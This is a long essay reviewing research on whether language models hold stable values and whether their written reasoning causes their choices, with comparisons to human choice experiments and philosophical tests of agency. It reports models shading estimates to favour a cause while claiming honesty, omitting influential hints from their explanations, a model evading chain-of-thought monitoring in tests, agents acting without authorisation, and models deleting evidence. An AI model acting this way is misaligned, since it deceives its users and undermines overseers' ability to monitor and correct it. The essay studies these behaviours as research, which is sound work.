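Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. A single scale of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

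By contrast, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, concluded that surveys are an unreliable way to measure models' cultural values. They tested whether the results hold when the survey design changes, whether a model that matches a culture on a few issues also matches it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. The two conclusions are compatible, since a survey often asks for a point on a scale, and a model may use scales inconsistently but still be able to say which of two things it ranks higher.

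The result about forced choices largely holds for newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models on real questions and work tasks. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). However, some weak models strongly favoured either the first or the second option presented, which can create circular preferences by itself. Without those models, the correlation between capability and circular preferences weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for work tasks. The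 work-task result could easily be due to chance.

A single scale can predict most of a model's choices even if the choices it gets wrong follow a pattern. Chawla and colleagues found that the number of orderings needed to describe a model varied widely. In the car dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five. But several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, since they can also come from confusion about a fact. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked which of two cities had more people, some of its orderings put Denver third in a list of 50 cities and another put it 41st.

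Forced-choice tests can also make a model look indifferent between outcomes when its answers don't depend on the question. If the model always picks the first option, swapping the order makes each outcome win half the time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) left a DeepSeek model out of one comparison for a similar reason. In the remaining eight models, translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average.

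Rewording has had larger effects on some older models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would kill one person to save several. Results for models such as GPT-4o and o3 varied by 69 to 100 percentage points across four versions of the prompt. Part of this variation may come from models refusing to answer when asked for advice, so it doesn't necessarily show that they switched from one choice to the other.

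### Changing the task

Most checks of this kind change only the form of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the model's task. Five models chose between 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes", and between 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. They were told to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or were given no task.

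Over more than 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the models' choices far more than rewording did. In 37% of comparisons between two tasks, a model's choices between countries differed significantly. The models still ranked broad categories of outcomes in much the same order, but the median shift in the rates at which they traded one outcome for another was a factor of 2.47. If, in a news article, a model treated ten lives in one region as equal to one life in another, a shift of that size would change the ten to about 25 or about four in a Reddit post.

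This undermines some of the most widely noticed results in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That may correctly describe GPT-4o's answers to that kind of question, but if such rates change this much between tasks, they are poor evidence of how the model values lives in general. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking the question without a task produced its own distinctive rankings, so that doesn't reveal the model's "real" values either.

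Some of these shifts are reasonable. A person may name one country as having the best vibes in a holiday video and another in a newspaper, because the two audiences want different things. A model may also be expressing the values of the kind of writer it is imitating. But the answers about life expectancy also changed, and neither a country's life expectancy nor the worth of a life depends on whether someone is writing an essay or a Reddit post.

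The most capable model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the task. Its choices between countries differed significantly by task in 33 of 60 comparisons, against 15 of 60 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. More capable models seem more consistent within a single setting, but they may not keep the same preferences in another.

### Consistent conduct

A model could answer questions about its preferences consistently without those preferences guiding anything else it does. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that language models express in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. Studying conversations can reveal values that no researcher thought to list. But the user, the subject and the request all change at once in ordinary use, so if a model stresses candour to one user and tact to another, observation alone can't show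 whether it is responding to different reasons or has no settled view.

Experiments can separate these possibilities. Wang and colleagues made each model start the task it had chosen. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, even when the dull and creative tasks required outputs of equal length. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear, choosing them over otherwise similar questions only about one time in seven on average. This preference seems stable, but it would be undesirable in a model that reports losses to banks.

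Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used medical decisions to estimate the preferences of four language models. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who must decide at once should diagnose it whenever its probability is above one in five. The researchers asked each model how likely an illness was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which relative weights on the possible outcomes would best explain each model's decisions.

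The costs that researchers calculated from the models' decisions matched between 61% and 82% of those decisions. The costs the models stated when asked matched only 24% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the calculated costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their policy easy to describe but is little evidence of how they weigh errors. Still, the gap suggests that asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out how it decides.

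*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in games. The researchers used models' answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. They then predicted what the models would do in the last round of each game, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than the researchers had predicted from its answers.

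Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

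When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the sponsor did affect their work. The experiment suggests that a high place in a model's ranking does not work as an incentive, but it doesn't rule out that the ranking influences other things.

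In other experiments, models' values did affect their work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure, but added that the estimate would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in steps to 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

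The result in one transcript could be due to chance, so Betley and colleagues also reversed the rule and compared the results. Most models leaned towards whichever answer would help the good cause. In another experiment, models had to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. Many models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred in separate conversations. This is better evidence of a lasting preference than asking the models again, because the preference affected a choice that was supposed to be random. Many of the biases were small, though, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue these values everywhere.

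The two sets of results may differ because the estimate directly determined where the money went, while good writing could only help win a competition. A model's values may affect which answer it gives more readily than how hard it works. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Betley and colleagues also found in an exploratory test that models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

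Resistance to change is separate from consistency, because a model could answer and act consistently and still do nothing to stop its developers from changing its values.

### People's preferences

People would also fail a strict test of consistency. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments on preference reversal, the gamblers' preferences form a circle much like the one in the athlete example. In one pair of bets from 1971, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

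Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $3.50 and wouldn't sell the long shot for less than $6. She prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safer bet, yet she chose the safer bet over the long shot. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 127 of 173 participants set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

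The amount people will pay for something can also depend on an irrelevant number. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed students several products, including wine and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits typically offered about three times as much as the 20% with the lowest. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were $56 and $16.

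An irrelevant number changed how much the students would pay but barely affected which products they preferred. Almost all of them would still pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

Trhlik and colleagues found that models' broad rankings stayed the same when the task changed, but the rates at which they traded one thing for another did not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. This instability shows in a model's choices only when the model is close to indifferent. If it strongly prefers one option, halving the strength of that preference may not change its choice.

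Forcing people and models to choose between two options may also make their values look less settled than they are. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, modelled a person who judges by several priorities at once. If she has to choose between two options that each serve a different priority, her answer may misrepresent what she wants. In their model, letting people say they are undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a way to do this with language models by adding "equal preference" and "depends" to the possible answers. For example, a person asked whether she values loyalty more than candour might well answer "depends".

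The comparison between people and models is still rough. Wang and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so their results can't show whether models are more or less consistent than people. Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the car dilemmas and found three main patterns, accounting for 59%, 26% and 15% of the choices. But those answers came from many people, so the patterns may reflect disagreement between people rather than inconsistency within each person.

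### How much stability agency needs

If agency required a perfectly consistent ranking of everything, hardly anyone would be an agent. Nor should it require exact exchange rates between the things an agent values. The students had no fixed price for a keyboard, but we still think they could choose one.

A more reasonable requirement is that strong preferences survive irrelevant changes, while weak ones may vary. The accountant might round a trivial expense up one day and down another. But if she reported a large loss when the manager asked by email and hid it when asked by telephone, we would doubt that she valued honest accounts at all. Likewise, a few reversals over small sums should have little effect on whether we think the model values honest accounts, but we should doubt that it does if it hides large losses whenever someone asks for the report as a blog post.

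The preference must also guide conduct in the area it concerns. If a model consistently ranks honest reporting first in questionnaires but then hides losses, only its questionnaire answers are stable. People also sometimes act against their stated preferences, so an occasional lapse shouldn't disqualify a person or a model from having a value. But a stated preference that made no difference to what the person or model did would not be a value in the sense of something that guides choices.

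This standard applies to one area at a time. There is fairly good evidence that current models have lasting preferences about some things, such as which tasks to take on and whether a good cause benefits. The evidence is much weaker for precise trade-offs between lives. A preference found in one model also may not exist in another. In Rivasseau's experiment, some models always deleted the evidence, some never did and others did so only sometimes. But each model received the same scenario every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether even the models that always refused would have deleted the evidence if the order had been worded differently.

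People can often resolve inconsistencies in their decisions by remembering earlier ones, which many models can't do. If an accountant decides not to disclose a loss and a colleague points out that she disclosed a similar one last year, she can remember doing so and either explain the difference or change her mind. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can do this only if someone gives it a record of its past choices. It therefore depends more on having consistent dispositions from the start, unless its developers give it a memory and it uses that memory to correct itself.

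## Whether deliberation produces the decision

An accountant with settled values might still refuse because she is annoyed with the manager, and think of the bank only afterwards. The model's reasoning could likewise be commentary on an answer that the rest of its computation had already determined.

A choice can result from weighing reasons even if the chooser describes that weighing inaccurately. The accountant might refuse because she pictures the bank losing its money, and later say that she was following a professional rule. She would be wrong about her reason, but she would still have acted on one. If she had refused only out of annoyance, explaining afterward that she was protecting the bank would not make her refusal the result of deliberation. An agent's reasons must therefore affect what it does, but its reports of them can often be inaccurate. Great apes, which List thinks plausibly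 make choices, never explain them.

### Causal control

List offers a way to make the causal question precise. On his account, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if two things are true:

- Without that state, the person would not have performed the act.
- With that state, in other similar circumstances, she would also have performed it.

His example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. If he had not intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had intended to vote yes in slightly different circumstances, he would still have raised his arm.

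The accountant believes that the bank will rely on her figures. This belief meets the first condition if she would have left out the loss had she believed the bank already knew about it. It meets the second if it would also have led her to refuse on another day, or by telephone. If annoyance caused her refusal instead, the belief fails the first condition, because she would have refused whatever she believed about the bank.

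The exact state of her brain usually fails the first condition too. If one neuron had fired a moment later, her brain would have been in a different exact state, but she would still have refused. So List thinks the better explanation cites her beliefs and intentions. He adds that giving people information or a motive usually changes what they do more effectively than interfering with their brains. For an AI system, he would ask whether the best explanation of its actions always cites the low-level algorithm or sometimes cites what the system represents and aims at.

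A real cause can fail the first condition if there is a backup. Suppose the accountant refuses out of concern for the bank, but her annoyance would have made her refuse even without that concern. By List's condition, the concern made no difference, even though it caused her refusal. Frankfurt's Black creates the same problem. An experimenter therefore has to remove the backup first, for example by having a colleague the accountant likes make the request.

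Causal control also doesn't require deliberation. An accountant who refuses out of a habit of honesty may meet both conditions, because her lasting concern for accuracy leads her to refuse, even though she didn't compare any options at the time. To find out whether she deliberated, we have to apply the conditions to the comparison itself and ask whether she would have acted differently if it had come out the other way.

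### People's explanations of their choices

People often explain their choices wrongly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. They described differences between the stockings instead.

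So position influenced many of the choices, and people left it out of their explanations. But the stockings were identical, so nobody had a reason to prefer one pair, and something other than a reason had to determine the choice. The experiment doesn't show what people would have done if they had had a reason, such as a hole in one pair.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the rest, many confidently explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness.

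Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who chose the better of two AI-written answers. On some trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice, and they noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

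In these experiments the swap came after the choice, so it can't show that the original choice lacked reasons. Some of Wu's participants missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they partly remembered why they chose it. People notice more of the swaps, between a third and a half, in experiments on their moral and political attitudes. The accountant would probably notice if the manager thanked her for agreeing to hide the loss.

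The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments come from quick, automatic evaluations, and that conscious reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. The experiments with stockings and photographs are not enough to establish this. To do so, researchers would need to change the moral reasons in a case and find that people's judgments stayed the same.

### The half-second before a movement

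Benjamin Libet's experiment, published in 1983, seemed to show that the brain makes a decision before the person is aware of it. Participants flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a movement. On average, this build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, but he thought a person could still veto them.

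In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation of the build-up. In their model, activity x drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short interval Δt it changes by

(I − kx)Δt + noise

where I is a weak, steady push towards moving and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. If the threshold is a little higher than that, only a run of upward noise can carry the activity across. Libet lined up his recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them, so he would have picked out exactly those stretches in which the noise had been rising. The average would show a slow build-up even if the brain had not decided anything when it began.

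To test the model, the researchers sometimes interrupted people with an unexpected click that signaled them to move as fast as possible. The model implies that people should respond fastest when their activity already happens to be near the threshold. The recordings showed a slow build-up before the fastest responses, although nobody could have been preparing to respond to a click that hadn't come yet.

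This removes the main reason for thinking the brain had decided half a second in advance, but it doesn't prove that the conscious urge caused the movement. Both experiments are also very different from the accountant's situation, because the participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. She has a reason to refuse and takes minutes to think about it, so what she thinks in the first minute can affect what she does in the tenth.

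### Cutting and altering a model's reasoning

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning more directly by stopping the model partway through and making it answer, or by rewriting a step and letting it continue. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises early work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short and inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer didn't depend on the text that was removed or changed.

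In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in the answer it gave. Suppose the confidence after each of the first five sentences is 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92. The fourth sentence brings by far the largest gain, 0.55, and they call it the commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That model reached the boundary 43 to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the problems, while one of Google's Gemma models often reached it after only 13 to 23%.

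They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, raising or lowering each by up to five:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged when the alterations came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when they came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer, even where the model writes that it is doubting or rechecking its work. This is slightly too strong, because altering half of the later numbers still changed the answer 28% of the time. The comparison also favours the earlier text, because when they altered it they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct the error.

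Before the boundary, the model often reached one or more other answers with high confidence and then abandoned them, which looks like a real change of mind. But the researchers left out problems that the model could solve without written reasoning, so their results show what reasoning does when it helps but don't measure how often it helps.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included easier questions. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning, and compared it with a second model that saw only the text so far. On questions that mainly required recall, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on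 the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its internal activity even on the harder questions.

The two studies seem to disagree about passages where a model doubts itself. Scalena and colleagues found many of them after the answer had settled, whereas Boppana and colleagues found them almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence had shifted a lot. Both could be right, since a model might change its answer early in a response and keep expressing doubt later. Boppana and colleagues did not consistently find that the doubts and the shifts happened at the same moment.

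Even when researchers can detect a model's answer early, the model may have weighed considerations to reach it. The network does a great deal of computation while processing the request, and it could compare honesty with obedience then. The model might decide to refuse before it writes a word, as an experienced accountant would before she speaks, and still refuse because of the bank. The lines it writes would then report weighing that had already happened.

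### What models leave out

Researchers check such reports by adding an influence whose effect they can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether they acknowledged the hints that influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning had made models rely on hints more, they mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

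Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had changed their answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They most often acknowledged hints supposedly taken from a stolen answer key (79.4%), less often hints that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer (53.9%), and least often hints that they had given the same answer before (35.5%).

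These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also asked each version of a question only once, so a few of the switches may have happened by chance.

A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only a model's final explanation may therefore get a much less accurate account than someone who reads its reasoning. But the reasons a model gives may still have influenced its answer, even when it leaves out a hint that made the difference.

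Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different arguments each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. A single contradiction could be a simple mistake, but if a model keeps answering yes and changes its arguments to fit, the arguments probably result from the answer.

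### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Newer models may make these tests harder to run. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra could not yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems.

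OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. The results therefore mainly show what Astra can do, not that it usually hides its reasons. OpenAI also says that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

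Reasoning can also become harder to follow because less of it appears in the text. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers found newer models increasingly able to solve hard tasks without writing out the steps in detail. Fortune (2026) reports that experts were concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that can repeat internal processing before they produce more text. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

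None of this makes a model less of an agent. An accountant who does sums in her head instead of on paper is still calculating, but her colleagues can't check her steps. To find out whether a model with little written reasoning deliberates, researchers will have to rely more on changing its situation or its internal activity.

### Introspection in models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity that goes with a word such as "dust", then added that pattern while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection and identify the concept. The report had to come before any mention of the word, because the model might otherwise have inferred the injection from its own output.

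Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. But when Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Lindsey also warns that models may invent many of the details they add.

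Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, it more often claimed the word as its own and made up an explanation. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. So the model's report depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text, but Lindsey could mislead the model by changing that state.

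Recognising a foreign word is much easier than explaining a refusal. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that comes closer to testing such explanations. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, as a buyer might give price twice the weight of size. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This suggests that a model's account of what it values can sometimes reflect what guides its choices, at least when researchers have recently trained it to use simple weights.

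### Comparing people and models

People and models both leave out influences on their choices when they explain them. Young's closest test to the stockings experiment moved the hinted answer to the first position without adding any text. This rarely changed the models' answers, and Young excluded it from the comparison of acknowledgement rates. The other hints were sentences that the models could quote, so the models' higher acknowledgement rates don't show that they are better than shoppers at identifying what influenced their choices.

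Both can also defend a choice they didn't make. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over people because their first reply was still in the conversation. When that reply contained a choice but no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always caught the error.

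Sometimes a change leaves a sign inside the chooser even when the chooser doesn't report it. Wu mentions studies of people's pupils that suggest some people register a swap without saying so. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar split in 19 models after researchers replaced a word in the models' own output. The text became measurably more unexpected to every model, but the models explicitly flagged a problem in only 1 to 46% of their replies and almost never said that someone had substituted a word.

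An explanation that a person gives after choosing can't have caused the choice. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, so that text is more likely to be part of the deliberation. People also think before they choose, but researchers can't remove one of a person's thoughts as they can remove part of a model's text.

The evidence on both sides mostly concerns choices unlike hers. Choosing stockings or when to move a wrist involves hardly any reasons, and examination questions have correct answers that don't depend on what the model values. Betley and colleagues' experiment with giraffe spots is closer to her case, because the models' values affected their estimates. But one model insisted it was being honest, so a model's own account can't be trusted to reveal such an influence.

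### Telling deliberation from rationalisation

For a decision like the accountant's, researchers could vary the facts and the written reasoning separately. They would give a model two versions of the manager's request, one in which the bank knows about the loss and one in which it doesn't, and save the reasoning the model writes for each. Then they would swap the reasoning between the two versions and have the model answer immediately.

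| Request | Reasoning the model receives | Answer if the written reasoning decides | Answer if the request alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank doesn't know | Written for this request | Refuse | Refuse |
| The bank doesn't know | Written for the other request | Agree | Refuse |
| The bank knows | Written for this request | Agree | Agree |
| The bank knows | Written for the other request | Refuse | Agree |

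Only the swapped cases, where the reasoning doesn't fit the request, can show whether the written reasoning affects the answer. If the answer follows the reasoning, the text helped produce it. If it follows the request instead, the model didn't need the text, but it may have weighed the facts internally or noticed the mismatch. Researchers could let the model continue writing to see whether it corrects the mismatch.

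Researchers would also need to test for rationalisation directly, by adding an irrelevant influence such as a note that the model agreed to a similar request last week. If, with the note present, the model agrees whether or not the bank knows, and writes a different justification each time, the note is producing the answer and the stated reasons play no part. If the answer changes with what the bank knows but not with the note, the facts are determining it. To check whether they do so through an internal comparison, researchers could suppress the activity that represents the bank's reliance on the figures and see whether the refusal disappears. This would test List's first condition inside the model.

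With people, an experimenter could ask for a provisional decision after one minute, reveal that the bank already knows, and ask again after ten minutes. An accountant who has only been collecting excuses for a refusal would find a new excuse, while one who is still deliberating should change her answer. An accountant who decided quickly for a good reason should also change her answer, so the test separates people who respond to reasons from those who don't, but it doesn't separate slow deciders from fast ones.

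A rationalisation can still affect what its author does next. Wu cites experiments in which people who had defended a face swapped for the one they chose later came to prefer it, and in which voting intentions shifted after researchers secretly reversed people's stated political attitudes. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer when researchers present it as the model's own, but not when they attribute it to another model. So an accountant who refused a request out of annoyance, but told herself she did it for the bank's sake, may actually refuse the next one for the bank's sake. A model's explanation could have this effect only if it stayed in the conversation, or if developers stored it or trained the model on it.

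## Tests for deciding whether a system is an agent

A model whose reasons affect its answers is unlike a lock, but it may still not be an agent as the accountant is. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests of agency. The accountant would pass all of them, but they give different results for thermostats, chess programs and the model that refused the manager's request.

### The intentional stance

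Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's make-up. We take the design stance when we assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as when someone sets an alarm clock without knowing how it works. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given what it probably believes and wants. A colleague takes the intentional stance when predicting that the accountant will refuse because she knows the bank relies on the figures and doesn't want to mislead it. An attempt to predict her refusal from the atoms in her brain would fail.

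Dennett decides whether a system is an agent by whether this kind of prediction succeeds. List quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Safety researchers often take this stance towards AI systems. For example, an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained test agents' unauthorised conduct by the agents' aims.

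List thinks Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. In List's view, successfully explaining a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that the system is an agent. He compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which is good evidence that its owner can drive but isn't what makes them able to drive.

The difference matters when the evidence is misleading. Suppose an operator in another room controls every movement of a robot lifeguard. Bathers could predict the robot very well by assuming it wants to save people, so it would seem to meet Dennett's definition. On List's view, finding out about the operator would give us a reason to stop counting the robot as an agent, because the beliefs and goals that explained the rescues were the operator's.

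A test based on usefulness alone would also count too many systems as agents. Someone who knows nothing about heating can predict a thermostat all winter by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that it is at 18°C. But the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, turn on the heating" predicts the same behaviour and is at least as simple, so talk of beliefs adds nothing.

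List makes a similar point about a chess computer. We can say that it chooses a move by considering every legal one, scoring each and making the move with the highest score. We can also describe it, without mentioning goals or options, as a system that is always in one of many possible board positions and follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. List therefore requires the agent description to be *clearly superior*, and he thinks that the thermostat and the chess computer fail this test.

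The requirement works well for the thermostat but less well for chess. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write out the fixed rule position by position. In practice we would state the rule as "make the move with the highest score", and List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scoring function to state the rule, our description may still involve choice. A human opponent will also do better by assuming that the program wants to win her queen than by thinking about its code.

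Running a copy of the program shouldn't count as a rival explanation, even though it would predict the program perfectly. If it did count, no program could pass the test, because a copy of a language model with the same random seed would also predict every token. List also notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and the manager can't learn why the model refused rather than complied by watching a copy refuse too. The test should compare only explanations that can answer such questions, and by that standard a strong chess program has a better claim to agency than List allows.

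### Agents and devices

To say when one explanation is clearly superior, we need a way of measuring how much better it is. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer one. They call any system that isn't an agent a device. A device model specifies directly what the system does in response to each input. An agent model specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best serves it. Each model assigns a probability to the behaviour that researchers observe, and Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the system is an agent:

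odds after observing = odds before observing × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the language model handling the accounts is an agent, a probability of 0.1. She then records its answers to a series of requests. The probability of those answers is 0.06 if the model is an agent that wants the bank to have accurate figures, and 0.002 if it is not an agent and just refuses any request containing the words "leave out". The first probability is 30 times the second, so the odds become 30 to 9, and the probability that the model is an agent rises to 30/39, or about 0.77.

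Orseau and colleagues use even prior odds, which would give 30/31, or about 0.97, in this example. Two careful observers with different priors can therefore disagree after seeing the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent models, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. In the device models, each move depended only on the triangle's previous move and the square in front of it. This restriction still allows hundreds of trillions of different rules.

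When the triangle ran in circles, the results favoured a device by more than 100 million to 1. They favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon, and by about 98,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. So a system can count as an agent without being very efficient, provided that no simple rule predicts its path better.

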